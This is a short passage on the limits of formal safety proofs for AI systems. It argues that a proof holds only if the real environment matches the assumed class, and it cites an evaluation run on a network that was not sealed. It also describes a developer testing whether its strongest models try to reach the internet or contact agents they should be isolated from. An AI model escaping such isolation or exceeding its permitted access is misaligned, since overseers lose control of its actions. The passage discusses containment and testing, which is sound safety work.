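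Even a proof for a well-chosen class of environments is useful only if the system's actual environment belongs to that class, which the proof can't establish. Anthropic's evaluations would have been harmless on a sealed network, but the network wasn't sealed, and neither Anthropic nor its partner had checked every route to the internet. OpenAI tries to keep the environment within bounds by training frontier models without live internet access, and it tests those bounds by having its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This can work while a developer controls the surroundings. After release, users connect the system to their own tools and data, and a developer who can't restrict those connections has to prove the property for a much larger class.
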